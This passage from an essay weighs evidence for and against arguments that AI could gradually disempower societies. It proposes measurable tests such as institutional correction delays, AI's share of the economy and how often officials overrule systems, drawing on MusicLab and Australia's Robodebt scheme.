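MusicLab, an experiment that Lerman discusses, does demonstrate a collective effect. Participants chose songs by unknown artists from lists ranked by earlier downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between groups that started under identical conditions, and its quality was a poor guide to its success. Researchers could see this only because each group had its own ranking, which is hard to arrange on a nationwide social network.

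Even a perfect experiment on political attitudes would not test the most important premise, which is that people lose the means to challenge the system. They can lose those means without changing their politics, and they can become more hostile to the other party while courts continue to overturn bad decisions.

### What would count against the catastrophic argument

If supporters of the argument expect the damage to be hard to see, they cannot treat the absence of visible damage as evidence for their view. They need to identify something that would look different if they were wrong.

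In the invented model, total damage is a poor warning sign. With 7 units of new damage a year and weakening repair, total damage rises by 7 units in the first year but by only 0.75 in the fourteenth, so it appears to be levelling off. It then accelerates, and repair stops by the twenty-ninth year. The share of damage that institutions repair gives an earlier warning, because it falls from 50% to 25% over the first fourteen years. In the safer case, with 6 units of new damage a year, the share falls to 30% and stays there.

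A test of the catastrophic argument could track how long institutions take to correct an error after the first credible warning, and how many of the people affected get a remedy. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, almost five years passed between the first legal advice and the end of debts based only on income averaging. If such delays stay the same or get shorter as AI makes more decisions, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Longer delays would support it, especially if the people checking a system came to depend on the same models as the people running it.

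Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how well democratic processes still work. Their account would look weaker if AI's share of the economy rose while voters kept their influence over governments. Pensioners are already a small test, since most no longer work but many governments take great care not to lose their votes. However, those governments still depend on other people's work, so the example can't show what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone to work.

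Kasirzadeh recommends monitoring for signs that several harms are approaching a critical threshold, but does not say where that threshold lies. A more practical test would be how quickly societies recover from smaller crises. If societies that rely heavily on AI recover from power cuts, cyberattacks and market crashes as quickly as others do, the claim that AI is eroding their resilience becomes less plausible.

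A better measure of reliance than the number of people who use AI would be how often officials, managers and doctors overrule a system when they have good reason to, and whether they could still do the work without it. A count of users would include someone who ignores an assistant's advice and so has not given up a decision, and it would miss a benefit claimant who never uses AI but loses money because an official followed a model's score.
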